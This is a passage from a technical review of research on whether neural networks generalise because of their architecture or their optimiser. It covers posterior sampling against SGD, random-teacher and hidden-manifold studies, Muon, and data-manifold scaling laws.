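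*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* objects that generalising well depends on the target function as well as on the network and training set. Suppose 90 per cent of the fitting region computes function A and 10 per cent computes function B. The hypothesis is true if the correct labels follow A and false if they follow B, even though the networks and training data are the same. The hypothesis is therefore a claim about how well an architecture suits a task, and evidence for it depends on where the targets came from.

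### Small image experiments

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* after testing guess-and-check on natural labels. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They learned to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using 2 to 32 examples. Such a network can fit the training set perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so bad solutions exist. Yet networks found by guess-and-check, with each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

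This comparison held only between networks with similar training losses. The loss was cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a classifier's outputs grow more confident, even after it classifies every training example correctly. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling up the weights lowers this loss without changing any classification, so Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights of each layer before computing it. They sorted the networks into bins by normalised loss and compared the two methods within each bin. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

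Binning networks by normalised loss can hide the effect under study. Suppose that networks with a low normalised loss get 95 per cent of new images right and networks with a high one get 80 per cent, whichever method produced them. If SGD finds mostly the first kind and guess-and-check mostly the second, the two methods have the same accuracy in every bin, although SGD is much more accurate overall. SGD's advantage comes from reaching low normalised losses, and binning removes it from the comparison.

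Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiments, also with natural labels, and found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. With each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights lay between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's starting weights to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed, because the scale of the weights does not affect how these networks classify.

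Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are nearly zero once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. The student therefore stays close to the first solution it reached. With smaller starting weights, the gradient keeps pushing the boundary away from the training images. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had already fitted to the data. The test accuracy of these networks improved in almost every case and ended up no different from that of ordinary SGD students.

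Random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The architecture and prior raise this to about 83 per cent, and well-initialised SGD raises it further to 96. The second gain is smaller in percentage points but removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors, so the architecture's and the optimiser's preferences both matter on this task.

Peleg and Hein varied width and depth to find out whether the architecture or the optimiser explains the effect of network size, using up to 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 training images. At every setting they collected 100 fitting networks from SGD and 100 from posterior sampling, and they repeated this for four training subsets. Wider networks did better when trained by SGD, but posterior samples did about as well at every width, and the probability that a random draw fits also stayed about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding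 layers made posterior samples worse and left SGD-trained networks the same or worse, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

The effect of width depends on how the loss is normalised. Chiang and colleagues found that, at equal normalised loss, guess-and-check improves with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this, then divided each network's output by its steepest slope over the training and test images. This relates the loss more closely to the distance between an image and the class boundary. At equal loss on this scale, accuracy fell with width. They therefore rely on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

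### A guarantee for narrow teachers

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that posterior samples generalise if a narrow teacher network produced the labels. The teacher need not be random. The labels are two classes, given by the sign of the teacher's output, and every weight in the teacher and student takes one of $Q$ values, including zero. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a student with uniformly random weights computes the teacher's function. A posterior sample then has an error below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of examples exceeds

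$$\frac{\log(1/\tilde p)+3\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The proof treats guess-and-check as choosing from a list of random networks drawn before the data. A network that computes the teacher's function fits every training set, so the search ends no later than the first such network. Finding one takes $1/\tilde p$ draws on average, which limits the length of the list. A network with an error of at least $\epsilon$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. The chance that at least one such network on the list fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/\tilde p$, which is small when $n$ is well above $\log(1/\tilde p)/\epsilon$. The full proof also accounts for the list's random length.

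The remaining step is to show that $\tilde p$ is not too small. In the earlier example, the tanh teacher has 10 inputs and 5 hidden units, and the student has 20 hidden units. Each network now classifies an input by the sign of its output. As before, copying the teacher's units and giving the surplus ones zero output weight fixes only 70 of the student's 220 weights, so $\tilde p\ge Q^{-70}$. With $Q=16$ possible values per weight, about 2,050 examples guarantee an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A student with 40 units needs about 2,600. A standard bound that counts all the student's weights requires more than 6,000 examples for the first student and 12,000 for the second.

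In deeper networks, surplus units are harder to switch off. Let $d_l$ and $d_l^*$ be the widths of layer $l$ in the student and teacher, with the inputs as layer 0. Buzaglo and colleagues obtained

$$\log\frac1{\tilde p}\le\sum_l\bigl(d_l^*d_{l-1}+d_l^*\bigr)\log Q$$

for ordinary networks, and

$$\log\frac1{\tilde p}\le\sum_l\bigl(d_l^*d_{l-1}^*+2d_l\bigr)\log Q$$

for networks in which each unit has an extra weight that scales its incoming signal. If two neighbouring layers each have 10 units in the teacher and 100 in the student, the first formula counts 1,010 fixed weights for that pair of layers and the second only 300. An ordinary network has to zero every connection from a surplus unit to a copied one, whereas a single zero scale silences the whole unit.

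The guarantee applies at sample sizes where guess-and-check is infeasible. In the 20-unit example, the bound on the average number of draws is $16^{70}$, or about $10^{84}$. The guarantee is weak at the much smaller sample sizes of the image experiments. With 32 examples and 95 per cent confidence, $\tilde p$ would have to be at least around one in a billion to guarantee an error below 100 per cent. The theorem is therefore compatible with the poor posterior samples that Peleg and Hein found. It also gives no advantage when the teacher is as wide as the student, the usual design in random-teacher studies, because the student then has no surplus units whose weights are free.

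Whether natural tasks have narrow teachers is unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound for ResNet-18, an image classifier with an error of about 30 per cent on the ImageNet photographs, would require a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights, to reproduce the correct labels. They could not check whether such a teacher exists, because training might fail to find it. They also extended the theorem to continuous weights in two-layer networks, provided the training inputs stay clear of the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. For Gaussian inputs, however, the clearance they measured was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

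### A planted matrix

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that the volume hypothesis can fail in wide networks and hold in deep ones. The teacher is a planted matrix $W^*$. The learner receives $n$ measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, and must predict measurements that weight the entries differently. The student is a product of $d$ weight matrices with an activation function $\sigma$ applied to the entries between them, for example $W_3\,\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1))$ when $d=3$. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. There are fewer measurements than entries, but $W^*$ has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few rows.

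The first theorem holds for activations with $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, such as tanh or no activation at all. As the width grows, with the tolerance for a fit held fixed, a posterior sample becomes no better than a network drawn from the prior. This happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussians. Suppose the measurements show that a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in the top row and 2 at the bottom left. If the matrix has rank one, the last entry must be 4. In a very wide random product, the last entry is still a Gaussian with mean zero, whatever the other three are.

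Gradient descent does much better under the conditions of an earlier theorem, which covers two-layer products without an activation and measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. From very small starting weights, gradient descent recovers $W^*$ almost exactly, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. The optimiser therefore has a preference for low rank that the wide architecture lacks.

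Depth also gives the architecture this preference. A product of many random matrices is nearly rank one because its strongest direction dominates, so the last entry in the example would come out close to 4. The second theorem covers products without an activation, where the planted matrix has rank one and the prior keeps the product's size constant. Under these conditions, the probability that a posterior sample generalises badly falls at least as fast as $1/d$. This result depends on the planted matrix having rank one, which is what the deep prior favours. The proof gives no reason to expect depth to help with a full-rank matrix.

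The simulations used a 5 × 5 planted matrix of rank one, 15 measurements of it, and eight trials per setting. Posterior samples of two-layer products generalised worse as width increased, until they did no better than random draws from the prior. At a fixed width of five, they improved with depth and approached gradient descent's performance. Gradient descent generalised well across these settings with tanh or no activation, but less well with leaky ReLU, which passes negative inputs through at a reduced slope. With the ordinary ReLU, guess-and-check needed too many draws to finish.

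These results are consistent with Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee for narrow teachers, because that guarantee requires more examples as the student gets wider, while the first theorem fixes the number of measurements and lets the width grow without limit. The theorem also fixes the tolerance, so it does not show whether posterior samples of a wide product would generalise if they had to fit the measurements more and more closely.

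### Larger training sets

Beyond a few dozen examples, researchers have to estimate volumes without waiting for random draws to fit. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* uses the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The algorithm starts with the same guess for every pair of accuracies and takes a random walk through the weights. It accepts a step from $(A,Q)$ to $(A',Q')$ with probability

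$$\min\Bigl(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\Bigr),$$

and after each step it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor above one. Common pairs quickly acquire high estimates, which discourage further visits. When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and continues, until the estimates hardly change. The highest value of $g$ among networks with perfect training accuracy then gives the test accuracy of a typical posterior sample.

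Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this method to a small network that learned a hand-designed spiral pattern. Typical networks that fit the training data had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended it to four tasks, including a spiral rule and natural data such as house prices and MNIST digits. They used simulation methods developed for molecules to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. Typical low-loss networks generally did better than networks trained by SGD. This advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one task it disappeared.

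These findings seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* proposes that the number of training examples explains the difference. Its experiments used 30, 300 or 600 examples with natural labels from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each weight was 1 or −1. The base network had about 76,000 weights, and the experiments also included a deeper version and a wider one. The table gives test accuracies for the base network. Gradient descent used the whole training set at every step. The last column divides the error of a typical posterior sample by that of gradient descent.

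| Images | Examples | Posterior sample | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

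Three networks, two image sets and two versions of gradient training (full-batch and mini-batch) give 12 comparisons. The accuracy gap between gradient training and posterior sampling shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 training examples, and in eight between 300 and 600. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the base network's posterior samples made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the optimiser's advantage grew when measured by the ratio of errors. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrank by both measures.

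The number of examples explains only part of the difference, because gradient training was still ahead by 5 to 14 points in every comparison with 600 examples, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found it behind. The studies also define a fit differently. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* counts every network that gets all the training labels right, while Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss. In classification, low-loss networks separate the classes by a wider margin, and much of SGD's advantage in Peleg and Hein's experiments came with wider margins. Networks chosen for low loss may therefore already have part of the advantage that SGD would otherwise add. Applying both definitions to the same networks and training sets would test this explanation.

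Extending the experiments to much larger training sets would take a lot of computing time. With 600 examples, a single estimate took between 304 and 645 hours on a machine with four to six graphics processors.

The studies also disagree about how the size of a network affects its posterior samples:

| Study | Source of targets | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Natural labels | Better, at equal normalised loss | — |
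| Peleg and Hein | Natural labels | Little change | Worse |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Planted matrix | Worse, down to chance | Better |
| Zhang | Hand-designed spiral | — | Better |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* | Natural labels | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |

Changing a network's width or depth changes which functions its prior favours, and whether this helps depends on the target function.

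Solutions that generalise equally well can also differ in how well they withstand further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) uses modular arithmetic to compare typical networks that fit the data with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. Both kinds generalised well before they were made to memorise new, noisy data. Afterwards, the typical networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75 per cent.

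### What teachers and natural labels each contribute

With natural labels, nobody knows how well an ideal learner with the sampler's prior would do. If posterior samples do badly, the examples may contain too little information, the task may not suit the prior, or the sampler may not have worked properly. Drawing a random teacher from that prior removes this ambiguity. A posterior sample then has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, so the experimenter can check the sampler against this ratio before comparing it with trained students. No optimiser can reach a lower expected error than the posterior mean.

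Researchers can also use teachers and planted matrices to test explanations of their results. The theorems attribute good posterior samples to surplus units whose weights are free, or to the low rank of deep products. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the teacher's width or the matrix's rank, respectively. In the image experiments, they can change the network but cannot adjust the complexity of the labelling rule as precisely.

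A random teacher is drawn from the prior, so it cannot show whether natural tasks, such as classifying handwritten digits, resemble the functions that an architecture favours. The image experiments provide direct evidence that a random LeNet's preference suits this task to some extent, since posterior samples conditioned on just sixteen labelled digits classified 83 per cent of new ones correctly.

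A regression teacher also leaves out one way SGD improves a classifier. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient keeps changing the student after it has every label right, which is why SGD could improve networks that guess-and-check had already fitted. With squared loss, a student that matches every target exactly has zero gradient, so training stops changing it. A regression study may therefore find no optimiser preference where a classification study of the same network finds a large one. To include this effect, the experimenter can use the sign of the teacher's output as the label and train with cross-entropy.

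### Muon and gradient descent

Comparing two optimisers takes less compute than posterior sampling. If the architecture, data and starting weights are the same and both students fit equally well, any systematic difference between the students comes from the optimisers. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, a fast optimiser that developers now use for large language models. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Gradient descent moves furthest along the strongest direction, whereas Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to about one and so moves about equally far along each direction.

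The choice of optimiser can change the order in which a network learns. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first, and a component of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to $\sqrt s$. With components of strength 4 and 1, the weaker one takes four times as long as the stronger under gradient descent, but half as long under simplified Muon. Unlike simplified Muon, gradient descent therefore passes through simpler functions on its way to the full solution.

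To test whether this affects the final function, Dragutinović and colleagues designed a linear task with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to map each number to a fixed vector, the same for all sources. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of sources. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these pairs, but only the student trained with SGD was right on the other 35. Its shared hidden layer had a rank of about four, enough for one common rule, while the layer trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank.

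The theorem on wide matrix products suggests that simplified Muon is closer than SGD to the architecture's own preference, although this comparison does not show it. In a very wide random linear network, the outputs for the unseen pairs would be almost independent of those for the training pairs, so posterior samples would fail on the unseen pairs, as simplified Muon does. SGD's success would then come from its preference for low rank. Drawing posterior samples for this task would test this idea.

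In a second task, a small transformer had to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD student handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, while the Muon student did badly on it. In both tasks, the correct solution was a rule shared between cases, which favours an optimiser that finds simple rules first.

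Learning the strongest feature first can also be a disadvantage. In a third experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that identified the digit, and tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD learned it first and Muon did better. A random-teacher study can make the same comparison by giving the teacher's units different output weights and recording the order in which each optimiser's students learn them.

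## Checking whether a finding carries over to real tasks

A preference that students show with random teachers may disappear on photographs or text. Natural inputs are strongly correlated, natural targets depend on particular features of those inputs, and real labels contain errors. A direct comparison between a random-teacher study and a natural task changes all three at once. An experimenter can instead add the natural task's properties one at a time and see when the finding changes.

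### A sequence of four tests

| Test | What it restores | What a change from the previous test suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, isotropic inputs | Nothing | – |
| Random teacher, natural inputs | Structure in the inputs | The finding depends on the input distribution |
| Trained teacher, natural inputs | A target function learned from the task | The finding depends on the kind of function to be learned |
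| Real labels, natural inputs | Label errors, and any part of the true rule that the teacher missed | The finding depends on noise or on the teacher's own limitations |

The trained teacher has the same architecture as the student. The experimenter trains it on the real labels, freezes it and uses its outputs as the student's targets, so the student can still represent them exactly.

Suppose the average functions of two learners differ by 8 per cent of the target's variance in the first two tests and by 2 per cent in the last two. This would mean that natural inputs alone make no difference, and that most of the preference disappears when the target comes from a real task. This conclusion holds only if the architecture, starting weights, loss function, target variance and fitting tolerance are the same in every test.

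Keeping the number of examples the same is not enough, because the number a student needs depends on its inputs. If a linear student's inputs have 784 components but are all combinations of the same 10 vectors, ten examples determine its output on every such input, whereas isotropic inputs would require 784. After training on those ten examples, two students that started from independent weight vectors of squared length 1 agree on all such inputs, but their expected function distance on isotropic inputs is still $2\times774/784\approx1.97$. The experimenter should therefore compare the learners over a range of training-set sizes and measure function distance on both natural and isotropic inputs.

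Another useful control is a random teacher on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the natural images. If the finding changes here, correlations between pairs of input components are enough to change it. If it changes only with the images themselves, some finer structure in them is responsible.

Two features may also matter only when they occur together. Adding a trained teacher on isotropic inputs covers the remaining combination of inputs and targets, and experiments with handwritten digits show why this is useful.

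### Where digits and random teachers differ

In their study of data structure, Goldt and colleagues trained pairs of students with sigmoidal units from independent initial weights on two tasks. One task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and the other was to learn the labels that a random teacher with four hidden units gave to Gaussian inputs. Both tasks had 784 input components and about 60,000 examples. After training, Goldt and colleagues measured how often the two students in a pair classified the same input differently.

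On new digits, students with at least three hidden units disagreed with each other roughly as often as they made errors. On Gaussian inputs, these students disagreed more as they got wider. With the random teacher, students at least as wide as the teacher, including much wider ones, learned the same function everywhere. Someone who had studied only the random teacher would have concluded that the starting weights hardly affect the learned function.

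The training curves also differed. With the random teacher, the error on new inputs stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, as in Saad and Solla's exact solution. Goldt and colleagues saw no such plateau with digits. But when they later compared students of different widths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the wider students first learned functions equivalent to those of narrower ones and only then improved on them. Plateaus therefore occur on images too, although a single training curve may not reveal them.

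### The hidden manifold model

Goldt and colleagues then looked for artificial data that would reproduce the behaviour seen with digits. In their hidden manifold model, each input starts as a short list $c$ of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, its latent coordinates. A fixed table $F$ of random numbers and a non-linear function $f$ turn these into an input with $N$ components:

$$x=f\!\left(\frac{cF}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

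The inputs therefore lie on a curved $D$-dimensional surface, or manifold, in $N$-dimensional space. A random teacher computes the target from the latent coordinates instead of from $x$:

$$\tilde y=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde v_m\,g\!\left(\frac{\tilde w_m\cdot c}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

The idea is that a few properties of a digit, such as its slant and stroke thickness, determine all 784 pixels, and that the label depends on these properties rather than on each pixel separately. Earlier studies estimated that MNIST has about 14 such dimensions, and the main experiments used 10.

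The table shows the results for students at least as wide as the teacher, and for wide students in the last two rows.

| Inputs | Targets | Do two students agree on Gaussian inputs? | Visible plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random teacher acting on $x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden manifold | Random teacher acting on $x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian | Teacher trained on MNIST | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden manifold | Random teacher acting on $c$ | No | No |
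| MNIST | Real labels | No | No |

Neither structured inputs nor a trained teacher had any effect alone. Only structured inputs combined with targets based on the latent coordinates reproduced the results for digits. In that case, the widest students disagreed on about half of all Gaussian inputs. An experimenter running the four tests in order would first see this change when a trained teacher replaces the random one, and could wrongly conclude that the target alone caused it.

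The third row of the table is weaker evidence than the others. The teacher had learned to classify digits with about 5 per cent error, but training on digits does little to constrain how a network classifies Gaussian noise. The labels it gave Gaussian inputs may therefore have reflected its starting weights as much as the digit task.

Using latent targets changes the source of the labels, but it also means that the student generally cannot reproduce the target, because $f$ was the sign function in the main experiments and the signs in $x$ do not determine $c$ exactly. An unrealisable target can cause disagreement even with Gaussian inputs, as it did when students were narrower than the random teacher. But that disagreement disappeared as the students got wider, while the disagreement with latent targets grew, so a simple lack of hidden units does not explain it.

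The function $f$ has to be non-linear. When Goldt and colleagues used $f(z)=z$, students of a random teacher that acts on $x$ also disagreed on half of all Gaussian inputs, for the same reason as the linear students above.

Structured inputs were enough to reproduce the mix of consistently easy and hard examples found in natural data. Goldt and colleagues trained 100 wide ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often each training image was classified correctly after training. Some images were classified correctly in every run and others in none. Hidden manifold inputs also produced easy and hard examples, whether the teacher acted on $x$ or on $c$, but Gaussian inputs with a random teacher did not. Different findings can therefore change at different points in the sequence, so each needs its own set of tests.

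### Gaussian equivalence

For large inputs, the hidden manifold model is nearly as easy to analyse as Gaussian inputs. Student and teacher use the data only through the weighted sums that enter their hidden units,

$$\lambda_k=\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt N},\qquad \nu_m=\frac{\tilde w_m\cdot c}{\sqrt D}.$$

Each sum adds up many weakly related terms, so together the sums are approximately Gaussian. The error on new inputs then depends on the first-layer weights only through the covariances of these sums:

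$$Q_{kl}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_k\lambda_l],\qquad R_{km}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_k\nu_m],\qquad T_{mn}=\mathbb{E}[\nu_m\nu_n].$$

These take the place of the overlaps between weight vectors in Saad and Solla's error formula, which still holds for centred inputs.

When $f$ is the sign function, the covariances come out the same as if each input component were

$$x_i=\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,u_i+\sqrt{1-\tfrac2\pi}\,z_i,$$

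where $u_i$ is the corresponding component of $cF/\sqrt D$ and $z_i$ is independent Gaussian noise. About 64 per cent of the variance carries information about the latent coordinates, and the other 36 per cent acts as noise. A student with few hidden units therefore learns the same things from the curved manifold as it would from a noisy linear copy of the latent coordinates.

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, proved that the sums are approximately Gaussian when the inputs come from a generator with one layer of weights, provided that individual student weights and the correlations between input components are not too large. They conjectured that the equivalence also holds for deep generators and supported this with experiments. Their equations for stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples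 matched simulations in which the inputs came from image generators trained on CIFAR-10.

Where the equivalence holds, a random teacher should give the same results on natural inputs as on Gaussian inputs with matching covariance. Results for isotropic inputs then need only a change of covariance to apply to images. The theory assumes that the number of hidden units stays small as the input dimension grows, so wide or deep students can behave differently on the two kinds of input. It also assumes that the labels come from a random function of the latent coordinates, which may not be true of real labels.

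### Random teachers on photographs

A random teacher contains no information about which photographs show cats or lorries, but a student that imitates it on photographs can still learn features that help tell them apart. Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues showed this in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) with two standard image networks, ResNet18 and VGG11. Each network had an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, followed by a few more layers. They used Adam to train the student, without labels, to match the outputs of an untrained teacher with the same architecture.

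To measure feature quality, Sarnthein and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features, this time using the real labels. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. STL10 and TinyImageNet are two further collections of photographs.

| Images used to test the features | Network | Untrained teacher | Student trained on the same collection | Student trained on TinyImageNet |
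|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 35.5% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 36.6% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 11.6% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 12.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| STL10 | ResNet18 | 24.2% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| STL10 | VGG11 | 24.7% | 46.2% | 45.9% |

A linear classifier on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 reached 39.0 per cent, so the untrained networks made the classes harder to separate and the students made them easier. Students trained on TinyImageNet did about as well as students trained on the test collection, so they had picked up properties that many photographs share.

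Accuracy rose steadily as the number of synthetic training images in the style of CIFAR-10 grew from 500 to 5 million. Training on Gaussian noise instead produced no improvement, whatever the number of inputs. The improvement therefore came from the images and not merely from moving the weights away from their starting values.

The students also resembled networks in the early stages of ordinary training. Sarnthein and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet18 on real labels, removed its smallest weights and reset the rest to their earlier values. Resetting the weights to random starting values cost the sparse network much of its accuracy. When the weights were reset to their values in a student of a random teacher, the network stayed accurate, much like one reset to its state after one or two passes of labelled training. Training runs that started from the same student but saw the labelled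 images in different orders ended in roughly the same low-error region, whereas runs from a random start ended in regions separated by a large barrier.

Most of these results come from students that started almost exactly at the teacher's weights, where the loss is zero, but moved away and settled at a different local minimum. Adam may have contributed, since it can take large steps even when the gradient is small. A run with plain gradient descent would test this. These students did not fit their targets as well as they could have, so their features are not evidence of a preference among interpolating solutions.

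To vary the distance between the two networks, Sarnthein and colleagues started students at

$$\theta_S=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T+\alpha\,\tilde\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}},$$

where $\theta_T$ holds the teacher's weights and $\tilde\theta$ is a fresh random draw. Results were similar for $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.6, and at 0.6 the student's starting weights still have a correlation of about 0.55 with the teacher's. Beyond that, training slowed and the features got worse. Students with independent starting weights, the usual design in studies of inductive bias, still improved on the teacher. Sarnthein and colleagues call this improvement considerable in one place and slight in another.

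Natural inputs bring task structure into a study even if the teacher is random. If an architecture looks better suited to photographs in such a study, the reason may be that its students are learning regularities in the images that are unrelated to the teacher's function. To measure how much they learn in this way, one could repeat the study on Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as the images and train a linear classifier on the students' features in both cases.

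### Learning curves on images

Some theories of random targets predict numbers that researchers can compare with real data. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, studied how fast the error of kernel regression falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Kernel regression predicts the target for a new input by combining the training targets according to a kernel, which is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. On real images the error fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta\approx0.4$ for odd and even MNIST digits and $\beta\approx0.1$ for two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. Two kernels gave about the same exponents.

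Their teacher was a random Gaussian function, which is also what a very wide random network computes. Such a function is a sum of waves, and the strength of the waves falls with their frequency $|w|$ as $|w|^{-\alpha_T}$. In $d$ dimensions, neighbouring examples are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so a learner can recover only waves with frequencies up to about $n^{1/d}$. The error is the total strength of the remaining waves:

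$$\sum_{|w|>n^{1/d}}|w|^{-\alpha_T}\sim n^{-(\alpha_T-d)/d}.$$

If the student's kernel also favours low frequencies strongly enough, then $\beta=(\alpha_T-d)/d$. For the Laplace kernel, which produces rough functions, $\alpha_T=d+1$, so $\beta=1/d$. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

Applied directly to pixels, the formula implies that the true rules are implausibly smooth. A random function of this kind in $d$ dimensions has about $\beta d/2$ continuous derivatives. With 784 pixels and $\beta=0.4$, the rule for telling odd from even MNIST digits would have about 157, and the CIFAR-10 rule would have about 154. Spigler and colleagues therefore estimated the dimension of the images from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the dataset grows. They found about 15 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, which lowers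 the derivative counts to about 3 and 2. These values are plausible, but nobody has measured the smoothness of the true rules independently, so this is not a strict test of the formula.

A more general version of the theory did make a testable prediction. A kernel divides any target into components, ordered from the easiest to learn to the hardest, and $n$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $n$. Spigler and colleagues measured how much of the real labels lay in the later components and used this to predict exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. The small discrepancy for CIFAR-10 matters when extrapolating, because halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many examples with an exponent of 0.1 and about 20,000 times as many with 0.07. The prediction also used the real labels, so the account of how the learner works carried over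 from random targets, but the exponents did not, because they depend on the task.

### A scaling law tested with random teachers

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, asked a related question about the size of the network. With plenty of data, the loss often falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is now the number of weights. They proposed that a network divides a $d$-dimensional manifold into about $N$ small regions and fits a simple function in each. The regions have width $s\approx N^{-1/d}$. Inside each one, a linear function approximates a smooth target with an error proportional to $s^2$, so the squared error is proportional to

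$$s^4\approx N^{-4/d}.$$

The predicted exponent is therefore $\alpha\approx4/d$. In four dimensions, halving the loss takes twice as many weights, and in 20 dimensions it takes 32 times as many. The exponent can be larger than $4/d$ if the target has an unusually simple structure.

Sharma and Kaplan used random teachers to vary $d$ directly. Each teacher had 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 600 units. They left between 2 and 19 of the inputs active and set the rest to zero, then trained students of many sizes on fresh inputs and measured $\alpha$. They also estimated $d$ separately from the students' last hidden layer, using the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. The measured dimension was close to $4/\alpha$ for both squared error and cross-entropy.

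However, the measured dimension was usually smaller than the number of active inputs. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that this was partly because random teachers' functions were too simple to use all the inputs fully. They drew 5,000 teachers, fitted a straight line to each teacher's output along many random slices through the input space, and kept the teacher that these lines fitted worst. The number of active inputs rose by 5.48 per unit of $1/\alpha$ with ordinary teachers and by 4.61 with teachers screened this way, which is closer to the predicted 4. The screened teachers had at most nine inputs, so the two figures do not cover the same range, but the change fits the earlier finding that much of a random teacher's output is linear.

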